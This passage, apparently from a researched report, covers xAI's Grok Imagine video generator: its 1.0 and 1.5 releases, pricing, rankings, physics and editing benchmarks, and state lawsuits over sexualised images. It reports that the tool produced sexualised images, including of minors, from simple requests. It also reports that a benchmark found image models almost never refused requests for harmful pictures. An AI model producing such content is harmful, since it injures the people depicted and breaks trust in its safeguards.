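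Virginia and Oregon filed similar lawsuits on 23 November against SpaceX, X and xAI, among others. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so they argue in part that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Rankin reported that Virginia accused X of making false or misleading statements in January, because people could still make the images on Grok's separate app and website. Virginia also argued that restricting the tool to subscribers had "simply made that generation profitable". It is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and for the companies to give up any profits from the violations. The possible total is unknown because the number of violations has yet to be proved at trial.

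xAI, by then under its new name, replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. This fits poorly with AI Forensics' finding that simple requests were enough. In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX had put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

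## The API and version 1.0 (January and February 2026)

On 28 January 2026 xAI added video generation to its API, and on 2 February it announced Grok Imagine 1.0 for people using Grok's website and apps. The two releases had different customers and limits, but many reports treated them as one launch. Business Today, for example, wrote that xAI had released the API "alongside" version 1.0. Some app users had received the main improvements before either announcement.

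### What changed in the apps before 1.0

In mid-November 2025 Musk promised 15-second videos and much better sound by the following week. On 20 November an early tester posted a 15-second battle scene, and IBTimes UK reported that Musk had kept the promise. But most users did not yet have 15-second videos, and two months later Musk announced ten-second clips as a new feature.

On 15 December, LatestLY's *‘Grok Imagine Radically Better Now’* (2025) reported Musk's claim that the tool had greatly improved. Users replied with clips that showed more natural movement than those from July. LatestLY gave its own article the highest trust rating because it had checked Musk's account on X, which confirms that he made the claim but not that it was true. The comparison with July also doesn't show how much had changed since version 0.9 in October.

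Grok Imagine began making ten-second clips on 21 January, with what Musk described as better video and "much better audio". According to Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026), Musk was reposting a user who had noticed the change and added that the full rollout was still to come. Users couldn't yet choose the length of a clip. Dunya News' *xAI launches 10-second video generation in Grok Imagine* (2026) gave the previous limit as five seconds, but six is more likely because it matches earlier reports and Dogra's *6 New Features of Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026).

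Much of what xAI announced on 2 February had therefore reached some users 12 days earlier. On the day of the announcement, Musk said version 1.0 was "now in wide release", according to Storyboard18, which fits a gradual rollout. The January clips probably came from 1.0 or a late test version, although Musk gave no version number at the time. He did not mention resolution either, so 720p may have come later than the extra four seconds.

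### Did the API and the apps run the same model?

xAI did not say whether the API and the apps ran the same model, so testers can't assume that results from the API apply to the apps. *Grok Imagine API* (2026), xAI's announcement of 28 January, called the model "our most powerful video-audio generative model yet" without giving a version number. xAI later updated the page with rankings from 4 February, two days after it announced 1.0, but still didn't mention the number.

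Most of the evidence suggests that version 1.0 and the API model are the same. Business Today wrote that developers could get 1.0 through the API, and *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also treats the two as one model, though neither explains why. The video company invideo, which worked with the API from the start, lists only two generations of xAI's video model, "Video 1.0" and "Video 1.5". The name "Video 1.0" may be invideo's own, because xAI sold that model as grok-imagine-video, but xAI uses "1.0" in its developer log for the image model of the same generation.

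The log has an entry for video generation in January but none for a new video model in February. The missing February entry is weak evidence, since xAI also left out the June release of version 1.5.

That June release is the main reason to doubt that the API and the apps used the same model in February. According to xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the company put Video 1.5 on the API but a variant called Video 1.5 Fast in the apps. It may have done something similar in February, perhaps by giving app users a copy that needed fewer steps. The apps' shorter clips don't prove that the models differed, because a company can cap the length of clips from any model. The API and the apps most likely used one model or two close variants of it.

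### Limits and access

Version 1.0 made clips of up to ten seconds at 720p in the apps. Developers using the API could request any length from one to 15 seconds, at 480p or 720p, so they were the first customers to get the 15-second clips Musk had promised in November. Clips from both the apps and the API included sound. TestingCatalog (2026) listed seven aspect ratios for the API, from widescreen to vertical.

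xAI's system returns an identification number for each request for a clip, and the developer's program then keeps checking until the clip is ready to download.

Reports disagree about who could use 1.0 in the apps. Dogra described it as part of SuperGrok and wrote that users needed a paid plan. DeepLearning.AI reported that it came at no extra charge with X's Basic and Premium plans, and that Premium users could make longer videos. Some free access must have remained, because LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reported its end in March. These accounts could all be partly right if xAI let most people make some videos but reserved the longest and highest-resolution ones for certain plans.

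xAI clearly divided its customers that way by late March. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on a new plan called SuperGrok Lite, which cost $10 a month and limited videos to six seconds at 480p. Subscribers to the cheapest plan thus got clips of about the same length and size as everyone had probably received from version 0.9.

### Why longer and larger clips are expensive

The four extra seconds and sharper picture together multiply the computation needed to generate a clip. xAI hasn't published how it compresses video, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume 24 frames per second, Wan's compression (eightfold in height and width, fourfold in time) and the two-by-two grouping that Cosmos used, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

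A six-second clip at 24 frames per second has 144 frames, which become 36 time steps. A 480p frame is about 53 tokens wide and 30 high, or 1,590 tokens, so the clip has 36 × 1,590 = 57,240 tokens. A ten-second clip at 720p has 60 time steps of 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens each, or 216,000 tokens in total.

| Clip | Time steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Comparisons (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
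| 6 seconds, 480p | 36 | 1,590 | 57,240 | 1 |
| 10 seconds, 480p | 60 | 1,590 | 95,400 | 2.8 |
| 6 seconds, 720p | 36 | 3,600 | 129,600 | 5.1 |
| 10 seconds, 720p | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 14.2 |
| 15 seconds, 720p | 90 | 3,600 | 324,000 | 32.0 |

The last column assumes that the network compares every token with every other. A ten-second clip at 720p has nearly four times as many tokens as a six-second clip at 480p and needs about fourteen times as many comparisons. The larger frame accounts for more of the increase than the extra length. At 48 tokens per second, ten seconds of sound would add only 480 tokens.

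Total computation would grow somewhat less than fourteenfold, because a network also processes each token separately, and that work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. If comparisons made up two thirds of the computation for the small clip, the larger clip would need about 2/3 × 14.2 + 1/3 × 3.8 = 10.7 times as much. Engineers can reduce this by comparing each token with only part of the clip, but distant parts may then stop matching. Step distillation also saves computation by reducing the number of passes, though each remaining pass needs as much as before.

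xAI also had to pay this cost for a very large number of clips. In its announcement of 1.0, it wrote that Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. That is 41.5 million a day, or about 480 every second. If each clip lasted six seconds, the service was producing 48 minutes of footage per second. If each took ten seconds to make, about 4,800 clips were in progress at any moment.

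The figure covers roughly the month of January, before the wide release of 1.0, and most of the clips probably came from the earlier version. It therefore doesn't measure demand for 1.0, although it appeared in the same post. xAI also didn't explain whether it counted every variation the apps produced or only the videos users requested. Social Media Today asked how many of the videos were sexual and how many showed people who hadn't agreed to appear in them, which can't be determined from the total. The worst of the scandal over sexualised images came in the same month.

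### Sound, motion and following the prompt

xAI called 1.0 its "biggest leap yet". It promised "dramatically better audio", smoother motion and a big improvement in following prompts, but its posts about the release gave no measurements of any of these. The evidence consisted of clips that xAI and its users had selected, along with a few outside impressions.

Outlook Business' *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0* mentioned expressive character voices and background music that fitted the picture. xAI posted two clips of characters speaking with feeling, but TechSpot thought they showed that matching lips to speech was still a challenge. Because xAI chose the clips, this flaw is more informative than their good points.

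Dogra tried two prompts. One asked for a tea seller serving an office worker and a robot in an Indian city of the near future, with a line of dialogue for each of the three and the noise of traffic, footsteps and clinking cups. The other asked for two dragons that fly through a storm, threaten their enemies and roar. The tea stall was the harder test because the model had to give three speakers the right lines in the right order, and match each voice to the right mouth, within ten seconds. Dogra liked the dragons' deep voices and roars but didn't single out the tea stall's sound for praise. Dogra found both videos clearly far from perfect, but didn't list the errors.

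Oliver Campbell of the games company Capcom placed a cartoon character in a fast, realistic scene and found that the model could keep the two styles together at high speed, but that the picture got worse over time and was "very messy at 10 seconds". This was one user's test of an unusually difficult scene, but if the result was typical, the seconds that xAI had just added were the weakest part of the clip. One possible cause is that developers often train on short clips first and longer ones later, so the model is trained on fewer long examples.

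Other demonstrations were much longer than ten seconds. Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, made a 50-second film in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. A film of that length needs at least five clips. Making them separately takes a fifth of the comparisons that one 50-second clip would need, but the user has to make sure the android looks the same in each. The film therefore shows what a skilled person could do with 1.0, but not how well the model itself keeps a character's appearance consistent.

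Another user advertised a cartoon almost a minute long as made "from scratch with Grok Imagine 1.0". TechSpot reported that the cartoon's maker had combined several AI tools, so viewers can't tell how much of the quality came from Grok Imagine.

xAI also said that 1.0 understood follow-up prompts. A user could ask for a street scene, for example, and then ask for the same scene at night. xAI didn't explain how this worked. The prompt rewriter might combine both requests into one new description, in which case the generator would start afresh and the street itself would probably change. Alternatively, the generator might edit the clip it had already made, which the API could certainly do.

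### Editing a video with a prompt

Without editing tools, a user who gets a good clip with one wrong detail has to generate the whole clip again and may lose everything that was right. HeyGen, one of five companies whose praise xAI quoted in its API announcement, said its customers could now make quick changes "instead of completely leaving it to luck".

xAI's announcement described several kinds of edit. Users could add an object, remove one or swap it for another, and they could change a product's colour. They could turn a sunny scene into autumn, winter or fog, redraw footage in a different style, or turn a black-and-white sketch into a moving picture. Another function, "Add Performance", let people animate a character with their own acting. The person's video supplies the movement, while the character keeps its own appearance.

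xAI's *Video Overview*, a guide for developers, includes an example of a portrait video with the instruction "Give the woman a silver necklace". To do this well, a model has to find her neck in every frame and keep the necklace in place as she moves. It also has to match the metal's lighting to the rest of the scene and hide the necklace whenever a hand passes in front of it.

xAI hasn't disclosed its method. In a common design, a compressor turns the original video into tokens, and the network receives these together with the instruction and the noisy tokens of the new clip. During training it sees pairs of videos, one before and one after a change, and learns which parts to copy and which to alter. Such pairs are scarce, because few people film the same scene twice with and without a necklace, so developers often have to create them artificially.

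Parts of a video that should stay the same can change slightly during editing, as with Aurora's edits to still pictures. xAI's *Video Editing* says only that the model keeps everything else "as close to the source" as it can. xAI also published tests against two rival editing tools, which the next section covers.

Editing had tighter limits than generation. An edited video had to keep the original's length and aspect ratio. By May 2026 xAI accepted only originals of up to 8.7 seconds for editing, although it would generate new clips of up to 15 seconds. The design described above may explain this limit. If the network has to process the original and edited clips together, editing 8.7 seconds of video involves 17.4 seconds' worth of tokens, slightly more than generating the longest new clip.

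xAI kept using this first model for editing after it had newer ones for generation. In a developer guide dated 13 November 2026, xAI still listed grok-imagine-video as the model for changing an existing video with a prompt.

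## How version 1.0 compared with its rivals

Two public rankings of video generators, both based on blind votes, placed version 1.0 at or near the top when it came out. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it first in both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Google's Veo 3.1. At LMArena, now called Arena, it was first in image-to-video with 1,400 points, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1,395. In text-to-video it was fourth with 1,362, behind Veo 3.1 with 1,371 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro with 1,369.

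On the Elo scale, a five-point lead means voters should prefer Grok's clip to Veo's about 50.7% of the time, and a nine-point deficit lowers that share to about 48.7%.

These gaps are too small to establish an order. Telling 50.7% apart from an even split would take about 18,500 direct votes between the two models. By 10 February, xAI's model had received 13,668 votes against all its rivals combined. In the image-to-video table that Arena (2026) published that day, it scored 1,402 ± 9 points and Google's best model scored 1,401 ± 12. Arena calculated that xAI's true rank could be anywhere from first to fourth. In the text-to-video table of 27 January, Arena put the range at first to seventh.

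These votes show that xAI had joined the leading group less than six months after releasing its first video generator. Google, OpenAI and xAI held the first seven places in the January table, and the eighth model, from Alibaba, was 91 points behind xAI's. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 63% of votes.

xAI's own announcement made the lead at Artificial Analysis look more comfortable than it may have been. xAI printed a table with Grok Imagine in first place, Veo 3.1 Fast in fourth, Veo 3 in fifth, Sora 2 Pro in ninth and Sora 2 in twelfth. It left out second and third place, which probably belonged to Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo.

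The two arenas may have disagreed about text-to-video because they had different voters. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* attributes its scores to "validated private evaluators", whereas LMArena lets ordinary visitors vote. DeepLearning.AI disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, had invested in Artificial Analysis, which is a reason to check Artificial Analysis' ranking against LMArena's. The LMArena ranking broadly supports it.

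Sound probably didn't affect version 1.0's first-place ranking at Artificial Analysis, which ranks clips with and without audio separately. At least one of the rivals listed at launch, Kling 2.5 Turbo, made silent clips. If voters compared all the clips without sound, the ranking is no evidence for xAI's claim of "dramatically better audio".

The model's rank fell over the following months, although its score hardly changed. Arena ranked it sixth in text-to-video on 6 March, with 1,358 points, and eighth on 12 May, with 1,357 points from 108,058 votes. Newer models had overtaken it, and the leader, from ByteDance, had 1,457 points, implying that it would win 64% of votes against xAI's model. The model did better at animating still images. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* still placed it fifth among models without audio, 40 points behind Google's Gemini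 Omni Flash.

### The price of a clip

xAI's clearest advantage at launch was its price. Developers paid $4.20 per minute of video with sound, or seven cents per second, so a ten-second clip cost $0.70. At the prices DeepLearning.AI reported, the same clip cost $2 with Veo 3.1 and $5 with Sora 2 Pro. Kling 2.5 Turbo matched xAI's price but without sound.

Reported prices for the two expensive rivals vary by source. RCTV (2026), a weekly roundup of AI video news, listed quite different rates in June.

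| Model | Ten seconds, DeepLearning.AI's prices | Ten seconds, RCTV's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo, no sound | $0.70 | not listed |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | not listed | $1.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $5.00 | $3.00 |

RCTV's price for Sora 2 Pro is for 720p video, so the $5 figure may be for a higher resolution. Providers can also charge different rates with and without sound, or may have changed their prices between January and June. Grok Imagine 1.0 was cheaper than both rivals in either column, but its price advantage over Sora 2 Pro could be fourfold or sevenfold.

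Most users make several clips before they get one they want, so the price of a usable clip matters more than the price of an attempt. If one attempt in five succeeds, a usable ten-second clip from Grok Imagine costs $3.50 on average. If every Sora 2 Pro attempt succeeded, Grok Imagine would still be cheaper than Sora's $5 clip, but not its $3 clip. Neither xAI nor the arenas have published how often users keep a clip, so it is unknown which model costs less per usable clip.

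### How long users had to wait

xAI measured waiting times by sending the same ten prompts to each model ten times. Each request was for an eight-second clip at 720p. xAI then took the median, the value in the middle when all the waiting times are in order. This is a reasonable method, because repeating each prompt evens out some of the variation and a few stuck requests hardly affect a median.

However, xAI reached Grok Imagine, Veo and Sora through their developers' own APIs and all the other models through fal.ai, a company that resells access. Any delay at fal.ai therefore counted against those other models. xAI also didn't give the dates or times of day of its tests, which matter because users wait in a queue when a service is busy.

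Grok Imagine 1.0 took an average of 110.1 seconds to generate a video in Artificial Analysis's tests, according to DeepLearning.AI, which didn't give the length of the clips. Two of its cheaper rivals were faster, with Vidu Q2 taking 39.1 seconds and Kling 2.5 Turbo 89.2. MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 took 167.1 seconds, and Sora 2 Pro took 448.4, about four times as long as Grok Imagine.

*SpaceXSI*, a page from another reseller, OpenRouter, gives a median of only 22.69 seconds for xAI's model. Part of the difference could come from the choice of average. If nine requests take 30 seconds each and a tenth request takes 830 because it waits in a queue, the mean is 110 seconds but the median is 30.

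Clip length also affects generation time. OpenRouter reports that the model makes 13.8 seconds of video per minute of waiting, which implies that a typical clip there lasted about five seconds. OpenRouter's page uses the company's new name, so it is at least eight months newer than the launch figures, and xAI may have added machines or made the model faster in the meantime. The 22.69-second figure is therefore not comparable with a rival's figure from Artificial Analysis.

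### xAI's editing test and two outside checks

xAI ran its own comparison of version 1.0 with Kling O1 and Runway's Aleph on video editing. Human raters saw the results of two models side by side and chose the better one. The source videos came from *IVEBench* (2025), a public collection of 600 videos for testing edits that users request in words.

| Share of comparisons that Grok Imagine won | Against Kling O1 | Against Runway Aleph |
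|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| Following the instruction | 53.1% | 57.4% |
| Consistency | 60.6% | 63.1% |

Against both rivals, Grok Imagine did better on consistency than on following instructions. xAI didn't define consistency, but in editing it usually means leaving the rest of the video unchanged and keeping it stable from frame to frame. The overall figure against Aleph is higher than both figures below it, so it can't be their average. Raters must have answered a separate overall question, perhaps influenced by how good the clips looked.

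xAI did not disclose how many raters or comparisons there were, which makes the smaller leads hard to judge. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on 57% would be about ten percentage points, and Kling O1 might really be just as good. With one comparison for each of the 600 videos, the margin would be about four points. The overall lead would then be real, but the 53.1% for following instructions could still be chance.

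It is also unclear which videos xAI used. Those in *IVEBench* run from 32 to 1,024 frames, or up to about 43 seconds at 24 frames per second. If xAI's 8.7-second limit for editing already applied in January, the company must have shortened the longer videos or left them out. xAI also used human raters instead of the benchmark's own scoring, which combines standard measurements with judgments by AI models and covers video quality, how well the edit follows the instruction, and how faithful it is to the original. That choice is defensible, but it means xAI's percentages can't be compared with other *IVEBench* results.

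Grok Imagine also ranked first when the team behind LMArena opened a blind-vote arena for video editing, according to *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*, a blog post from a company that sells AI video tools. Second place went to Kling-o3-pro, not the Kling O1 that xAI had tested, so this ranking isn't a direct check of the 57%.

*V2V-Bench* (Liu, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok Imagine in more detail with Veo 3.1 and the open model Open-Sora 2 on 41 editing tasks. A program compared each edited video with its original. Grok Imagine scored 0.57 for keeping the outlines of objects in place, against 0.29 for Veo and 0.22 for Open-Sora. It scored 0.53 for preserving the original movement, against 0.18 for Veo. But the three models were nearly level at following the instruction, with scores of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.61.

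This is roughly the pattern in xAI's own test, where the advantage was larger in preserving the video than in carrying out the edit. But preservation scores favour a model that changes too little. If the user asks for a new background, a model that leaves the old one in place will keep more of the outlines. The scores for following instructions may also be nearly equal because the measure is too coarse to detect differences between the models.

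Human judgments on a smaller set of four videos, with ten tasks each, help with both problems. Grok Imagine won 73% of its comparisons on following the instruction and Veo won 53%, so Grok Imagine's high preservation scores did not come simply from ignoring the request. Veo won 79% of its comparisons on aesthetics, against 48% for Grok Imagine. These percentages depend heavily on who was judging, because two of the three annotators gave the same answer 96% of the time but each agreed with the third only about 55% of the time.

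Grok Imagine also failed a basic check of video length in all 41 tasks. Given a video of 192 frames, it returned 185, about 0.3 seconds less, while Veo returned all 192. An editor laying the new video over the original would have to correct this by hand. The researchers attributed the missing frames to difficulty with longer videos, which is unconvincing because the model could generate 15-second videos.

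The compressor could be the cause. If it keeps the first frame separate and merges the rest in groups of eight, as Nvidia's did in Cosmos, it can only produce clips whose length in frames is one more than a multiple of eight. The longest such clip that fits into 192 frames has 185 (1 + 8 × 23). This is only weak evidence about xAI's design, since one number in eight would fit the pattern by chance.

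### Does the model get physics right?

Voters in blind comparisons can prefer a beautiful clip even if a ball in it falls the wrong way. Two academic tests in 2026 instead compared Grok Imagine's clips with what should have happened. Both used the API model, which was most likely version 1.0 or a close variant.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested video models against films of 66 real experiments, such as falling dominoes, each shot from three angles. Each model received one frame and a description of the set-up, and had to generate the next five seconds. A program compared the generated clip with the real film on four points: where things moved, where and when they moved, where and how much they moved, and how closely the pixels matched.

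The first three measurements use the overlap between the areas of movement in the real and generated videos. Suppose movement covers 100 squares in each, and 50 of these are the same. The overlap is 50 out of the 150 squares covered in either video, or 0.33. Because real experiments vary, the researchers filmed each one twice and divided the model's result by the overlap between the two films. If that overlap is 0.67, the model gets 0.33/0.67, or about 50 points out of 100. The final score is the average of all four measurements. A perfect score means the generated clip matched the first film at least as well as the second film did.

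| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

Grok Imagine ranked first, but its score of 34.8 still falls far short of realism. It scored 52.7 for where things moved, but only 21.4 when the timing also had to be right. Sora 2 and HunyuanVideo each scored about 27 on that second measure.

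The ranking also depends on the prompts. The table uses prompts that the researchers had rewritten to be clearer and to suit each model. With the benchmark's original prompts, Wan scored 34.8 and Grok Imagine 32.7. If each model is judged on whichever set of prompts gave it the higher score, the two tie.

Sora 2 scored 40.6 with the original prompts in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release. By April 2026 it scored only 15.7 with the same prompts, and Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test to make sure. OpenAI had presumably changed the model or the way it ran. Grok Imagine therefore beat the version of Sora 2 available to customers in spring 2026, but not the version OpenAI first released. The test did not include Veo or Sora 2 Pro.

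Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, used simulated scenes instead, which let them calculate the exact position of every object. They gave eight models the first frame of each of 100 scenes, in which objects fell, bounced, rolled down ramps or hit each other. For their main measurement, they divided the typical distance between objects' generated and correct positions by the distance the objects should have moved.

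Grok Imagine's error on this measurement was 2.30, the third lowest after ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Fast (1.98) and Seedance 2.0 (2.02). Veo 3.1 had 2.47, and the worst model had 2.84. An error of 2.30 means that an object's distance from its correct position was typically more than twice the distance it should have travelled. Every model did worst on the simplest scene, a single falling object. Jain and Wu explain that an early mistake in a long fall makes all the later positions wrong too. A clip can be physically plausible and still differ from the simulation, so the error partly measures how well a model predicted one particular outcome.

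The models whose frames looked most like the correct video generally had the worst motion. The correlation between visual similarity and motion error was 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. One likely reason is that most of each frame is background, so a model that barely moves the ball gets nearly every pixel right. Grok Imagine was an exception, with fairly high visual similarity and fairly accurate motion.

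The two tests give only limited support to xAI's claim of better motion. They show that Grok Imagine was competitive with other models in early and mid-2026, but neither included version 0.9, so they can't show how much xAI had improved on it. Their scenes also had a fixed camera and no people.

OpenRouter ranks models on individual prompts, and the rank of xAI's model can vary greatly with the prompt. It tied for first out of 27 when a person had to turn and walk out of the frame, but for only 20th out of 29 when the camera had to circle a statue of a horse exactly once and end where it started. These two results are weak evidence of its average performance.

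### Sound and safety

There is less evidence about sound. In *Beyond Time Shifts*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 185 prompts for events that make a noise. They trained an AI model on people's choices between soundtracks, then used it to score how well the sound fitted the picture. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored highest. They labelled the xAI entry "Grok-3", the name of a language model. It was presumably Grok Imagine, but it could have been version 0.9 or 1.0.

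The scoring model agreed with people on 72% of pairs of soundtracks, so its scores are only a rough guide, especially to small differences. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that xAI led in sound as it did in some of the picture rankings. The leaders also had plenty of room for improvement. In *BRITE*, which tested implausible scenes, Sora 2 scored 0.76 for making the right sound but 0.55 for making it at the right time. Veo 3.1 scored 0.69 and 0.63.

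Blind votes don't measure safety either. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested whether still-image generators refuse requests for pictures that may look harmless but could help someone cause harm. Almost all of the eleven models complied almost every time. The xAI model in the test was Grok Imagine Image 2.0, which came out six months after version 1.0. It refused 1.05% of the requests, compared with an average of 2.45% for the eleven models.

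## Longer videos, version 1.5 and cuts to the team (March to December 2026)

In late March 2026 OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, one of Grok Imagine's best-known rivals. The same week, Musk responded that xAI was "doubling down" on video and that the next release of Grok Imagine would be "epic", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). That release, version 1.5, came in June. xAI's engineers also worked on making videos that last a minute or more, which would take more than improving ten-second clips.

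### The trouble with joining clips

Users were already making longer videos by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Ethan He, who led a small xAI team working on long videos, told Latent Space that this sometimes works, but the quality drops after a few repetitions.

One likely reason is that errors accumulate. The last frame of a generated clip already contains small errors, such as a slightly smeared face. The model continues from that frame as if it were correct, and the next clip adds errors of its own. The last frame may also be one of the worst in the clip, as it was in one user's test of version 1.0.

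A single frame also leaves out a lot of information. It can't show whether a ball in mid-air is rising or falling, so the ball may change direction between clips. It contains no sound, so a character's voice may change. If someone leaves the room before the last frame and then comes back, the model has to generate a new face.

To extend a video, Google's Veo 3 used the last second of the previous clip instead of the last frame, which Ethan He considered slightly better. A second of video shows which way things are moving and may include speech. But a character who is silent during that second can still have a different voice in the next clip. Ethan He also said a video extended to a minute this way looked much worse at the end than at the start.

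### Keeping the earlier clips

xAI's solution was video extension, which generates each new clip using all the previous ones. The model can therefore draw on what each character sounds like and which objects have appeared. Ethan He said that creators loved the feature. It was available by June 2026, when Ethan He described it after leaving xAI, but the interview gives no launch date. xAI publicised this kind of work so little that one of the interviewers complained about it.

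The main obstacle to longer videos is the number of tokens. Ethan He put five seconds of Cosmos video at 50,000 to 60,000 tokens. At that rate, a minute takes 600,000 to 720,000 tokens, and a ten-minute scene takes six to seven million.

The cost of remembering grows with every clip. Suppose a user wants a minute of video in six ten-second clips, and one unit is the number of comparisons between tokens that a single clip needs. Six separate clips then cost six units. With extension, the network has to compare the second clip's tokens with those of both clips, which takes two units. The third clip takes three, and so on:

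1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units

This assumes that the network doesn't revise the earlier clips. Generating the whole minute at once would take 6 × 6 = 36 units of computation. Extension takes less, but still 3.5 times as much as six clips without any memory, and the last clip alone takes as much as six separate ones.

Ethan He said that keeping every earlier token would soon become unmanageable, but didn't explain what xAI did instead. One known method, from the paper FramePack, keeps the latest second in full and shrinks earlier frames more the older they are. If the latest second has 11,000 tokens and each earlier second gets half as many as the one after it, the total never exceeds 22,000, however long the video is. But the second ten seconds before the latest one gets only about 11 tokens, far too few to preserve a face.

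Ethan He's team also saw extension as a first step towards a "world model", by which he meant a long video that responds to a user's mouse, keyboard or voice in real time. A spoken conversation with an animated character allows a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Collecting one group of four frames for the compressor can take 167 milliseconds, which leaves about 33 for everything else. Compressing fewer frames at a time would shorten the delay but produce more tokens, which would make the memory problem worse.

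### Up to seven reference pictures

A long video repeats itself a lot, so the model doesn't need most of the earlier footage at any moment. If a character appears in the first clip and returns in the last, the model needs the character's appearance but not most of what happened in between. Ethan He helped build a second feature, reference-to-video, to provide this kind of visual information. The user uploads up to seven pictures of people, objects or places, and the model puts them into a new clip.

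References take far fewer tokens than a full history. A still at the Cosmos frame size has 3,520 tokens, so seven stills have 24,640, about as many as two seconds of video and less than 4% of the tokens in a full minute. xAI hasn't published its own figures, but the reduction should be similar for any model that compresses pictures and video this way.

The user has to choose the pictures, though, and the pictures don't record what happened in earlier scenes. If a character broke a window in the second clip, a portrait of the character won't show that it should still be broken in the fifth. One of the interviewers called the method cheating and asked what would happen if a film needed a hundred references. Ethan He agreed that it was an intermediate solution and thought a model should eventually look back through its own video and pick what it needs.

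Ethan He described the seven-picture limit in June, so an earlier model must have had the feature before xAI added it to version 1.5 on 31 July. That update, announced in xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), also added voice references, which let users supply a recording along with a character's picture. xAI promised the same face and voice in every scene. This addresses the changing voices that Ethan He had described, but xAI gave no measurements of how often it worked.

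xAI first released image and voice references in its apps to American SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy subscribers, with other plans to follow within days. Developers could use image references immediately but had to request access to voice references, and xAI didn't say why. Someone could also use the references to imitate a real person's face and voice, and xAI didn't mention consent in the announcement.

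### An agent that plans the video

The third approach uses a language model to direct the process. Grok Imagine's Agent mode, still in beta when Ethan He discussed it in June, splits a request such as "make a one-minute video" into smaller tasks. In the demonstration on Latent Space, it generated a series of still frames and then began joining material with FFmpeg, a free program for cutting and combining video.

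Some users had expected this from an ordinary video model. When xAI first released its editing tool, Ethan He saw people type "Edit this video to be one minute". The editor could add or remove objects but could not carry out such a request, whereas an agent could plan and generate more shots.

An agent can also give some jobs to ordinary software. If a title has to appear at the twelfth second, a video model may show it late or misspell it, but an editing program will place it precisely. The agent can also make several versions of a shot and keep the best one. Ethan He acknowledged that this makes using an agent more expensive than generating a single clip.

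When asked for a minute of video in the demonstration, the agent delivered 36 seconds. This was only one attempt, but it suggests the agent could not reliably follow even a simple instruction about length. One interviewer thought such agents weren't very good yet, while the other was impressed with this one.

Ethan He predicted that video agents would be "a big hit" by the end of 2026, and that the turning point would come when their work was good enough for advertisements. At the time of the interview, xAI had not published a blog post about its own agent. On 16 June, it announced that users would be able to run several agents at once and organise their work into projects.

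### Version 1.5

xAI first offered the new video model to developers on 3 June, in a preview version. xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) describes a model that animated a still picture at up to 720p. xAI recommended preparing a separate still for each shot, animating them and then chaining the shots together. This avoids the build-up of errors that comes from continuing a last frame, because each shot starts from a clean picture. The disadvantage is that the viewer sees a cut wherever one shot ends and the next begins.

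Cloudflare resells access to the model, and its documentation, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, lists clips of one to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, the same range as the previous model. It also lists editing and extension, but Cloudflare may have copied these two options from the older model's interface, since xAI described the preview only as image-to-video and in November was still directing developers to the older model for editing.

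Developers paid slightly more for the new model. The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) lists the preview at eight cents per second, so a ten-second clip cost $0.80, up from $0.70 for version 1.0.

On 16 June xAI made version 1.5 generally available to developers and put a faster variant, Video 1.5 Fast, in the Grok apps. xAI claimed that movement was more consistent throughout a clip, with fewer distortions and "more believable weight and momentum", and that speech was clearer and better synchronised. Like version 0.9, the model generated sound and picture together.

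Speed was the only improvement for which xAI gave figures. Video 1.5 Fast made a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, down from "40+ seconds" with the previous model. xAI called this almost double the speed, which would be accurate if the previous model had typically taken 45 to 50 seconds, but going from 40 seconds to 25 is an increase of only 60%. Users still waited more than four seconds for each second of video, far from the real-time responses that Ethan He's team had hoped for.

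Version 1.5 could not make a video from text alone until 31 July. xAI said the new text-to-video function "pairs our image generation with image-to-video", so Grok made a picture from the prompt and then animated it. The first Grok Imagine had worked in much the same way.

The July update also added 1080p video (1920 by 1080 pixels), which the model generated at that size instead of enlarging a smaller clip. Without stronger compression, going from 720p to 1080p increases the computation by about the same factor as going from 480p to 720p, because each step multiplies the pixels per frame by 2.25. xAI offered 1080p for text-to-video and image-to-video but didn't list it for clips with references, for which the model has to process extra tokens. xAI rewrote its developer guide on 1 August so that most examples used version 1.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026).

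### How version 1.5 ranked

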